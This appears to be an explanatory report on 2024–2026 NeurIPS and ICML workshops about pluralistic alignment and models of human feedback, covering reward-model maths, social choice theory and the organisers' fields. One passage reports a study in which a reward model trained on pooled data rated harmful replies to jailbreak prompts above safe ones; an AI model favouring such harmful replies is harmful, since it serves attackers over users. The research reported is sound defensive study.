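# Workshops on pluralistic alignment and models of human feedback at NeurIPS and ICML, 2024 to 2025

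## What problem were the workshops about?

In 2024 and 2025 researchers ran three one-day workshops on the problem of training AI systems from human judgements when the people giving them disagree. The "alignment" in the workshops' titles means getting an AI system to act in line with what people intend and value. Two were editions of Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024 and in Vancouver in July 2025. The other was the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, held at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. Its second edition took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. ICML and NeurIPS are the two largest machine learning conferences.

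Both series began with a complaint about standard practice. On their page for ICML (2024), the organisers of the human-feedback workshop objected to "highly questionable assumptions" in current methods: that people act rationally, give unbiased feedback, and all hold similar opinions. The page for the next edition, at ICML (2025), has the same passage unchanged. The organisers of the newer pluralism workshop, ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), similarly wrote in their call that existing methods fail to capture the conflicting values of diverse populations. The assumption that everyone is alike enters the training process at one step, through one formula.

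### How a model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's preferences between answers. Engineers start with a model that can already follow requests. They show people a prompt with two answers and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a scoring function to these comparisons and train the model to produce answers that score highly. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with a reason, and the rejected one says that professors just have to deal with it.

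The engineers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer by giving each a numerical score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting version.

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, but it is now one of several methods used after a model's initial training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF mostly teaches style and preferences that are hard to write down, and people can differ on these without either side being mistaken.

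The usual formula behind a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the chances. To fit the model, engineers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

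Zeng and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly if each person perceives an answer's true score plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The model therefore treats disagreement as error, and it uses one set of scores for everyone. If 60 people out of 100 prefer answer a to answer b, the fit puts a ahead by 0.41, whether all 100 were wavering or 60 firmly preferred a and 40 firmly preferred b.

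### What the fit does with disagreement

The mistake doesn't affect the ranking of two answers, since the more popular one still gets the higher score, but it can change the winner among three. Suppose 100 people judge answers A, B and C. Sixty rank them A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A.

Suppose 60 people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to every other option in head-to-head comparison. The Borda count, which scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it, ranks B first. B gets 140 points (one from each of 60 people and two from each of the other 40), A gets 120 (two from each of 60), and C gets 40.

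Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same people's choices, with equal numbers of each comparison, gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B actually beats A 40% of the time.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
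| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No single set of scores can reproduce the middle column exactly, so the fit can only approximate it. At the best fit, each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total wins. For A, the right-hand column gives 42 + 78 = 120, as in the data. The scores therefore always rank answers by total wins, as the Borda count does.

B is defensible, because nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. The problem is that the engineer who fitted the model never chose between majority rule and Borda's rule, and may not know that a choice was made.

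Training then widens the gap. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard result that the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, B's lead of 0.31 makes it about 1.4 times as likely as A when β is 1. When β is 10, B is more than twenty times as likely, and the model almost never gives A, the majority's favourite.

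Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the example follows from a general result. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", and the identity of the person choosing is a main case. They proved that a single reward model fitted to comparisons pooled across hidden contexts ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

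Real data collection meets none of these conditions exactly. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that pipelines may show some kinds of answer more often than others, and that different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. In the example, if annotators hardly ever see C, the fit puts A ahead after all. So the Borda result is best read as describing the ideal case. In other cases, the aggregation rule depends on which annotators compared which answers.

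Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant, which helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students a lot. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, and the paper proves that no method limited to comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. The learned ranking does match that ranking if differences between people act like the same random noise on every answer. The paper also cautions that giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

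They tested the idea on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The hidden context is the instruction the annotator was following. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply, a reward model fitted to the mixture scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25% of cases, against 4% for a model fitted only to the harmlessness half. The harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. When they made the reward model output a spread of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end, the rate of preferring harmful replies fell from 25% to 13% for one version of the method, with a loss of two percentage points in helpfulness accuracy. This is good evidence that pooling conflicting judgements causes practical problems, though it comes from one dataset and a conflict between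 two instructions, not between people.

Borda's rule also gives people a reason to lie. If 21 of the 60 people who favour A report the order A, C, B, then B's count falls to 119, C's rises to 61, and A wins with 120. An annotator who understood the system could do this without being detected, since a false ranking looks like an honest one.

### Social choice theory

Economists and political theorists were studying this kind of problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Voting rules are familiar examples. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, picks A in the example, while Borda picks B. The Stanford chapter concludes that choosing a method is itself a value judgement. Anyone who fits a reward model to many people's comparisons is in effect running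 an election. RLHF researchers had already encountered this idea at a Berkeley meeting in December 2023, according to Interconnects' *Reinventing LLM alignment*.

Theorists compare aggregation rules by axioms, which are properties that a fair or sensible rule ought to have. Unrestricted domain means the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking also puts x above y. Non-dictatorship means no one person's ranking always prevails. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means the collective order of x and y depends only on how people order x and y, whatever they think of z. Borda breaks this last axiom. The 21 liars moved C above B without changing their order of A and B, yet the collective order of A and B reversed.

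Majority voting has a different defect, the Condorcet cycle. If three people rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is two to one. An engineer who looked only at the scores would think the three answers were equally good.

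Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies all four of the axioms above. A reward model always yields a ranking, whatever people's preferences are, and in the ideal case it respects unanimity and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem it must then violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and better optimisation will not fix that. There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. The Stanford chapter describes two, which are to rule out some kinds of preference in advance or to replace independence with a weaker axiom that Borda satisfies. One can also collect information on how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, but then somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

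### Three meanings of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference. Social choice theory, by contrast, ends with one collective result. Much of the vocabulary of pluralistic alignment comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024), a position paper in the main programme of ICML 2024. It argues that RLHF treats variation between people as noise when it is information, and it defines three ways a model could be pluralistic.

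*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces a Pew Research Center survey question that illustrates the definitions. Pew asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Of those who answered, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done.

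An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one reply that combines them. (The name comes from the Overton window, which in political science is the range of views the public finds acceptable.) For the education question, it would give the case for making spending a top priority, for putting other things first, and perhaps for not increasing it at all. A steerable model faithfully takes on a perspective that a user specifies. It could answer as someone who wants a smaller federal government, and equally well as someone who wants a larger one. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does, so about 54 of 100 replies would be "top priority" and about 4 would be "should not be done".

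Each definition leaves a hard decision to whoever applies it. For the Overton window, they must decide whether a view held by 4% of people is reasonable enough to include, and drawing the window too wide produces false balance. For a steerable model, they must decide which perspectives a user may steer it towards. For a distributional model, they must choose a reference population, and the model will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that it may be impossible for one model to satisfy all three definitions at once.

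The paper's empirical claim is about the distributional kind. Initial training on internet text rewards a model for predicting each continuation as often as it occurs, which pushes it towards the proportions found among the people who wrote the text. Alignment training has no such property, so the authors expected it to pull models away from human proportions. They compared LLaMA, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-3 models before and after alignment training, using international opinion questions and a 120-item personality test. They measured the difference from human answers by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answer shares match and grows as they diverge. For US opinion, Gemma's distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 and the larger Llama 2 model's from 0.37 to 0.53. GPT-3's rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and it fell on the personality test, though the authors could not confirm that the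 two GPT-3 models were a before-and-after pair. They presented the claim as a hypothesis with initial support, which seems right for a handful of models and multiple-choice questions.

Later work has mostly supported this. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer model families on seven datasets. The versions tuned to follow instructions matched the target distributions worse than the untuned versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. The paper shares a lead author with the roadmap, but the models and most of the datasets are new. The team also showed that the problem can be fixed by fine-tuning the untuned models on tasks with many valid answers. The resulting models matched the target distributions better than the untuned ones in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10, and worse in one. Jo reached a similar conclusion with a very small model. After training, its distribution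 of answers moved closer to the public's, even on survey questions absent from its training.

A much larger study, using a different measure, points to a similar conclusion. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, checking how well they predict what each person did. Further training made the predictions worse across model families. The effects are small, but in the Qwen family they grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

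Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) made the best counterargument early on, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 before and after alignment training. The original model tended to answer either yes or no, and its answer varied between attempts. The aligned model gave longer, more uniform replies, and far more of them presented both sides. Most of what it left out was unhelpful. On this evidence, alignment training reduces distributional pluralism and increases Overton pluralism, which may be a good trade for someone who wants advice. The evidence on content is narrower than the evidence on answer shares because it comes mainly from one small model family, and GPT-4 judged what each reply contained.

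Training can weaken a model's steerability, its ability to express another point of view on request, which had seemed safe for a while. In a controlled experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and checked at intervals whether the models could still argue the other side when asked. With more training, the models increasingly favoured the trained side in their default answers and became worse at following explicit instructions to take the opposing view. They rarely refused. Mostly they could no longer recognise which answer expressed the opposing view, and retraining on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability. Nobody trains a commercial model on a single one-sided signal, so the experiment shows a mechanism but not how strongly it affects products.

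### What a workshop paper is

This sort of evidence reaches machine learning researchers through main conferences and through workshops, which review papers much less strictly. NeurIPS and ICML each have a main conference with full peer review, author responses to reviewers, and published proceedings. The roadmap went through that process. Workshops are smaller events, usually a day long, that run alongside the main conference with their own organisers, topic and call for papers.

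The first human-feedback workshop, at ICML 2024, had typical rules. Its organisers asked for papers of four to eight pages and welcomed unfinished work, including manuscripts under review elsewhere. The workshop published no proceedings, so authors could later publish the same paper, or a longer version, at another venue. Reviewers did not know the authors' names, reviews were due two weeks after the submission deadline, and there was no rebuttal phase. The organisers told reviewers that "we are generally leaning towards acceptance" as long as a paper had no glaring technical flaws or ethical problems, and asked them to pay special attention to how it fitted the theme. According to its 2026 call, the pluralism workshop will assign at least three reviewers to each paper. It also accepts works in progress and publishes no proceedings.

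Acceptance at such a workshop is fair evidence that people in the field found the question worth discussing, but weak evidence that the result is correct. Many workshop papers are early versions of work that researchers later submit to a main conference, where review is stricter.

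## How did social choice theory enter the debate on human feedback?

From 6 to 8 December 2023, 27 people met at the University of California, Berkeley, for a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, organised it with Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday. The online participant list of SC4AI, the organisers' short name for the series, includes social choice theorists such as Marcus Pivato and William Zwicker, and people who train language models, such as Nathan Lambert and Hailey Schoelkopf. Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $26,000 for the workshop, according to its *University of California Berkeley AI Alignment Workshop*, and the money also allowed Heitzig to attend three machine learning conferences.

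Two months earlier, Mishra (2023) had already applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, along with a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about personal rights. Sen showed that no rule can work whatever people prefer, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide one matter that is private to them. Suppose two flatmates share an assistant, which could tell crude jokes to Ann only, to Ben only, or to neither. Ann prefers neither, then Ann only, then Ben only, because she thinks the jokes are worse for him. Ben prefers Ann only, then Ben only, then neither. If Ann decides whether she hears the jokes, "neither" beats "Ann only". If Ben decides whether he hears them, "Ben only" beats "neither". But both of them prefer "Ann only" to "Ben only", so the three results form a cycle. Letting everyone control their own chatbot can therefore conflict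 with what everyone prefers, though only if people care what other people's chatbots say.

More papers followed quickly. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues cite nine papers linking social choice to RLHF that became public between September 2023 and May 2024, while they were writing their own.

### What the two fields knew of each other

Lambert, who worked on RLHF at the Allen Institute for AI, described the Berkeley meeting a few months later in his newsletter, Interconnects. Although he had long specialised in reward models, he wrote in *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* that he had "no idea there were entire subfields of economics" working on the problems that interested him. He had accepted the invitation because some scientists he wanted to talk to would be there, and he came away "totally humbled".

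This is Lambert's own account, in an essay urging AI researchers to stop reinventing other fields' work, so he had some reason to make the contrast sharp. But the Berkeley computer scientists Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a paper Lambert co-wrote in October 2023 had already raised social choice as a way to analyse some of RLHF's problems. He had probably come across the term without knowing how much theory the field contained.

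Researchers in computational social choice, which studies voting and similar rules with the tools of computer science, have run a workshop every two years since 2006. Many of them consider themselves part of the AI community, but few had worked on aligning modern AI systems, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that grew out of the meeting.

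### The position paper's questions

The paper by Conitzer and colleagues appeared in the main programme of ICML 2024 in Vienna, which also hosted the first human-feedback workshop. It starts from the premise that fitting a reward model combines different people's preferences without anyone openly deciding how, and it breaks this step into separate decisions. Nine of its twelve authors had been at Berkeley, and four worked in philosophy departments. Lambert and Schoelkopf were also among the twelve.

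Ideally, everyone an AI system affects would give feedback on it. In practice, developers had recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. The paper suggests borrowing from research on citizens' assemblies, where organisers try to select a small group that represents the whole population. People could also elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone who may delegate it again. Small children and animals can't easily express preferences, so someone might have to represent them.

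The form of feedback should be natural for people to use, informative about their values, and usable for training. Free-text comments were natural and informative, but methods at the time could not train on them directly. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy and usable but would reveal nothing about values. The authors suggest letting people choose their format: a ranking, an approval vote, an imprecise rating ("between 7 and 9"), or a written comment. One model would translate each person's input into numerical ratings, and a second would learn from those ratings to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer.

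Applying social choice theory to human feedback requires deciding which options people choose among. Most RLHF pipelines offer a few answers to one prompt. One could instead treat every possible answer as an option, or ask people to choose between probability distributions over answers, since a language model's answers vary anyway. Theorists have also studied rules that pick several winners. A chatbot could merge three winning answers into one reply and present them as typical views. Choosing between distributions corresponds closely to what Sorensen and colleagues defined as distributional pluralism, and picking several winners corresponds closely to their Overton pluralism.

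In the paper's example, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. Three well-known voting rules each give a different winner.

| Rule | What happens | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
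| Ranked pairs | Majorities form a cycle, and the rule ignores the narrowest one, A over B | B, C, A |

With evenly spread comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model would rank C first, as Borda does. The authors want engineers to choose the rule openly. They propose reinforcement learning from *collective* human feedback, which adds an explicit aggregation step to the usual process. In the simplest version, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a chosen rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. Another version uses the model that predicts individual ratings to simulate a representative sample of the population, then combines the simulated ratings into a single reward.

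A more radical version skips this training. For each question, the system generates many candidate answers, simulates many people's opinions of them, and returns the winner of the simulated vote. This makes the choice of voting rule explicit, but the result depends on how well a model can predict a person's opinion from a list of characteristics, which the paper doesn't test.

### Which properties matter for a chatbot

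The paper then discusses which of the properties that theorists demand of voting rules matter here. Its strongest example is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't change whether some other option wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote. The property matters for human feedback because a language model often writes two nearly identical answers to the same prompt.

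The Borda count violates this property. In the earlier example, 60 people ranked A, B, C and 40 ranked B, C, A. Everyone ranked B and C on the same side of A, so C is a clone of B. A wins by 60 to 40 without C, but adding C makes B win by 140 to 120. An engineer could therefore reverse the result by sampling more answers that resemble B.

Strategic voting is a harder problem, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport. Suppose an annotator thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 10 and expects two colleagues to give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 makes it 4, which is closer to what the annotator wants. The median is 6 either way, so using medians would remove this incentive, provided annotators only want the result to be close to their honest rating.

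Conitzer and colleagues think some democratic norms should not carry over to human feedback. Elections treat all voters alike, but a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced annotators. The voters need not be people either. In constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles, each principle could count as a voter that ranks the answers.

### What social choice can and cannot offer

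The authors expect three benefits from a principled approach: a fairer system, more accurate feedback on factual questions, and wider public acceptance. They support the accuracy claim with research on how groups vote on questions of fact. They ran no experiments with language models, so the benefits remain predictions.

They respond more convincingly to the possible objection that feedback from diverse people would make a system behave inconsistently. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks a certain answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Most of them then judge the answer safe and most judge it helpful, but most also say the chatbot shouldn't give it. Theorists have methods for resolving this, such as choosing the consistent set of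 judgements closest to what people reported.

Social choice doesn't determine which people count as stakeholders, or how much expertise should matter. It also usually assumes that people have settled preferences. The paper cites research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their input had moral consequences, and it raises the question of whether correcting for such effects would reveal people's true values or remove inconvenient ones. A group also doesn't always need one collective answer. People who disagree could build separate AI systems, just as diners can split up and go to different restaurants, although those systems might come into conflict. The paper leaves the legal and political questions to other research.

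### Why theorems about voting don't carry over

Dai and Fleisig wrote at the same time as Conitzer's group but were more cautious about borrowing results from social choice theory. In a paper presented at a workshop of ICLR 2024, another large machine learning conference, they identify four differences between an election and RLHF.

- **The options.** An election has a short, fixed list of candidates. In RLHF the options are every possible prompt paired with every possible answer, and annotators see only a sample.
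- **The voters and their ballots.** Theorists usually assume a fixed set of voters who each rank all the candidates. Annotators may not represent the public, each compares only a few answers, and nothing guarantees who judges what.
- **The result.** An election produces a winner or a few winners. RLHF needs a numerical score for every option, including answers that nobody has judged. An equivalent voting rule would have to rate candidates who haven't stood yet.
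- **The test of success.** Theorists check a voting rule against axioms, or measure how much worse its winner can be than the best option. RLHF researchers check how well the reward model, or the language model trained on it, performs on new prompts.

So a theorem proved for three candidates and complete ballots doesn't directly apply to a reward model. To connect the two, Dai and Fleisig describe each answer by a list of numerical features and each person by the weight they give each feature. A person's score for an answer is the weighted sum, and people are drawn at random from a population. Learning from human feedback then requires both combining people's preferences and extending them to new answers. In their view, RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on extending preferences, which makes sense only if annotators don't seriously disagree.

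They rewrite three axioms for this setting. Under their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population scores answer a above answer b by more than some margin, the reward model must too, even if no annotator ever saw either answer. Consistency requires that if the rule puts a clearly above b for every sufficiently large subgroup, it also does so for the whole population.

The third axiom, Condorcet consistency, should protect majority preferences, but the new definition compares the population's average scores instead. If 60 people prefer a to b by one point and 40 prefer b to a by three points, the average favours b by 0.6. The rewritten axiom then requires the reward model to put b first, although most people prefer a. That may be a good outcome, but it isn't majority rule. Ranking by average benefit is also hard in practice, since Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons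 alone can't always recover that ranking.

Dai and Fleisig drop or downgrade other axioms, including the rule against ties and the requirement that an option must win if a majority ranks it first, because these make little sense when the aim is to score answers. They also consider strategic voting less pressing than Conitzer's group does, because there are so many options and the output is a score. They cite a result that even in a simple yes-or-no classification task, about 10% of evaluators must coordinate to change the outcome substantially. This is only partly reassuring, since 10% of a project with 40 annotators is four people.

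Dai and Fleisig most want to import the idea of distortion, which measures how much benefit a voting rule can lose because ballots don't record how strongly people feel. It is the worst case over all the strengths of feeling that could lie behind the ballots. The Borda count's distortion has no upper limit in single-winner elections. But they also cite simulations suggesting that Borda may be close to the best possible when the output is a full ranking, and a reward model's output is more like a ranking than a single winner.

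Dai and Fleisig suggest adapting the measure by letting some features matter more than the annotations reveal. An annotator may choose longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes equally often, but care much more that the model learns to avoid stereotypes. Engineers could then look for scores that hold up under the worst plausible weights, rather than the scores that best explain the data, as the usual method does. Dai and Fleisig only sketch this idea and provide no algorithm or experiment.

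### The theorists' own workshops

Meanwhile, the Berkeley organisers held a second SC4AI workshop at another conference, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in Santiago de Compostela, on 19 and 20 October 2024. Heitzig (2024) reported in *Save the date 19+20 October* that about 40 people had registered. The call for papers covered learning from collective feedback, constitutional AI, democratic input to AI, corrigibility (an AI system's tendency to let people correct it), and mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules that give people reason to report honestly.

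A separate series, Social Choice and Learning Algorithms (SCaLA), began on 7 May 2024 in Auckland at AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents. Its organisers were interested in any exchange of methods between social choice and machine learning. Machine learning could help design new voting or matching rules, and voting theory could help combine the predictions of several models by treating the models as voters. Pivato forwarded the call for papers to the SC4AI mailing list in *Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms (SCaLA-24) at AAMAS 2024* (2024), and remarked that the call didn't mention AI ethics or safety. Ben Armstrong, a SCaLA organiser who had been at Berkeley, replied that papers on those topics were welcome.

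SC4AI met at AAMAS in Detroit in May 2025 and at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris in February 2026. SCaLA moved to IJCAI, a general AI conference, for its 2025 and 2026 editions. SCaLA's 2024 call listed language models and learning preferences among its topics, but not RLHF. By 2026 it listed RLHF by name, so its subject matter had moved towards SC4AI's.

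After Berkeley, the theorists met at conferences on AI in general, on multi-agent systems and on AI safety, and neither series has met at ICML or NeurIPS. Their paper attracted attention in their own field. In February 2025 Heitzig wrote, in reply to Holliday's call for papers, *SC4AI'25* (2025), that the paper ranked third among the social choice papers of 2024 on the search engine Semantic Scholar, though he didn't say by what measure.

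Human feedback was only part of what they discussed. Going by the titles in the *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26 @IASEAI (UNESCO building)* (2026), two of the six talks in Paris were about combining people's views in AI systems, and the others covered subjects such as clustering and measures of human power. One of the two was an early presentation of Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which cites both Conitzer's group and Dai and Fleisig as advocates of the social choice approach. Heitzig planned to open a second session the next day with two fifteen-minute introductions, one to AI ethics and safety and one to social choice (*Call for participation*, 2026).

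## Who organised the workshops, and which disciplines took part?

Computer scientists did most of the organising for all three workshops and gave eight of the eleven invited talks. The table below lists 39 people who organised the workshops, spoke by invitation or sat on a panel. Only two of them, Lirong Xia and Ariel Procaccia, work mainly on social choice, and both took part in the first human-feedback workshop, in Vienna in July 2024. The position paper by Conitzer's group was published at the same conference in the same week, but none of its twelve authors is on the list.

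The last column gives the subject of a person's department if it covers only one, such as philosophy or economics. For people in computer science departments, companies and research institutes, it gives the field in which they publish most. "Machine learning" here includes robotics and other AI research. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers, and here it includes work with robots. Natural language processing is the part of computer science that deals with human language. "ICML 2024" and "ICML 2025" stand for the two human-feedback workshops, and "NeurIPS 2024" for the first Pluralistic Alignment workshop.

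| Person | Institution | Role | Main field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas Kleine Buening | Alan Turing Institute | Organiser, ICML 2024 and 2025 | Machine learning |
| Christos Dimitrakakis | University of Neuchâtel | Organiser, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Scott Niekum | UMass Amherst | Organiser, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Constantin Rothkopf | TU Darmstadt | Organiser, ICML 2024 | Cognitive science |
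| Aadirupa Saha | Apple | Organiser, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Harshit Sikchi | UT Austin | Organiser, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Lirong Xia | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Organiser, ICML 2024 | Social choice |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | Speaker, ICML 2024 | Social choice |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Speaker, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Tracy Liu | Tsinghua University | Speaker, ICML 2024 | Economics |
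| David Lindner | Google DeepMind | Speaker, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Daniele Calandriello | Google DeepMind | Panel, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | Panel, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Rin Metcalf Susa | Apple | Panel, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Panel, ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Belen Martin Urcelay | Georgia Tech | Organiser, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
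| Micah Carroll | UC Berkeley | Organiser, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
| Maria Teresa Parreira | Cornell | Organiser, ICML 2025 | Human-computer interaction |
| Andreas Krause | ETH Zurich | Organiser, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | Organiser, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
| Matthew Luebbers | Georgia Tech | Speaker, ICML 2025 | Human-computer interaction |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins | Speaker, ICML 2025 | Law and economics |
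| Valentina Pyatkin | Allen Institute for AI | Speaker, ICML 2025 | Natural language processing |
| Natasha Jaques | University of Washington | Speaker and panel, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
| Stephen Casper | MIT | Panel, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
| Yilun Zhou | Salesforce | Panel, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
| Goran Radanovic | Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | Panel, ICML 2025 | Machine learning |
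| Mikhail Terekhov | EPFL | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Machine learning |
| Moksh Jain | Mila, Montreal | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Machine learning |
| Ruyuan Wan | Penn State | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Human-computer interaction |
| Maarten Sap | Carnegie Mellon | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Natural language processing |
| Mitchell Gordon | MIT | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Human-computer interaction |
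| Dongyeop Kang | University of Minnesota | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Natural language processing |
| Caglar Gulcehre | EPFL | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Machine learning |
| Amy Zhang | University of Washington | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Human-computer interaction |
| He He | New York University | Organiser, NeurIPS 2024 | Natural language processing |
| Seth Lazar | Australian National University | Speaker, NeurIPS 2024 | Philosophy |
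| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | Speaker, NeurIPS 2024 | Machine learning |
| Michael Bernstein | Stanford | Speaker, NeurIPS 2024 | Human-computer interaction |

By this rule, 23 of the 39 work on machine learning, six on human-computer interaction and four on natural language processing. Four have their main post outside computing: Rothkopf in psychology, Liu in economics, Hadfield in law and public policy, and Lazar in philosophy. The social choice researchers, Xia and Procaccia, are computer scientists, so they too came from the part of their subject nearest to machine learning.

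Some of these labels are debatable. One could reasonably call Mitchell a cognitive scientist, since she has spent much of her career on how people and machines draw analogies. Others have worked outside their labelled field. Hadfield-Menell counts as a machine learning researcher, but he co-wrote the proof that links reward models to the Borda count. Radanovic's early research was in mechanism design, on how to reward people so that they report honestly. The table therefore probably understates how many of these people knew some social choice theory or a related subject.

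### Vienna, July 2024

The first human-feedback workshop, ICML's *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, took place on Friday 26 July 2024 at the Messe Wien conference centre. The organisers wanted to bring different communities together, discuss mathematical models of feedback and their shortcomings, and identify promising research directions. In their abstract, they invited "various disciplines besides ML, including computational social choice, behavioral psychology, and economics".

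These disciplines deal with two problems. The first is that people's choices may not reflect their preferences. An annotator who has already compared two hundred pairs of answers may start picking the longer one to avoid reading them, and a psychologist's model of effort could help correct for that. The second is that people who choose carefully may still disagree. If two attentive annotators differ over whether a joke is offensive, a model of effort can't determine whose judgement should count, which is a question for social choice. The organisers' complaint about unrealistic assumptions covered both problems.

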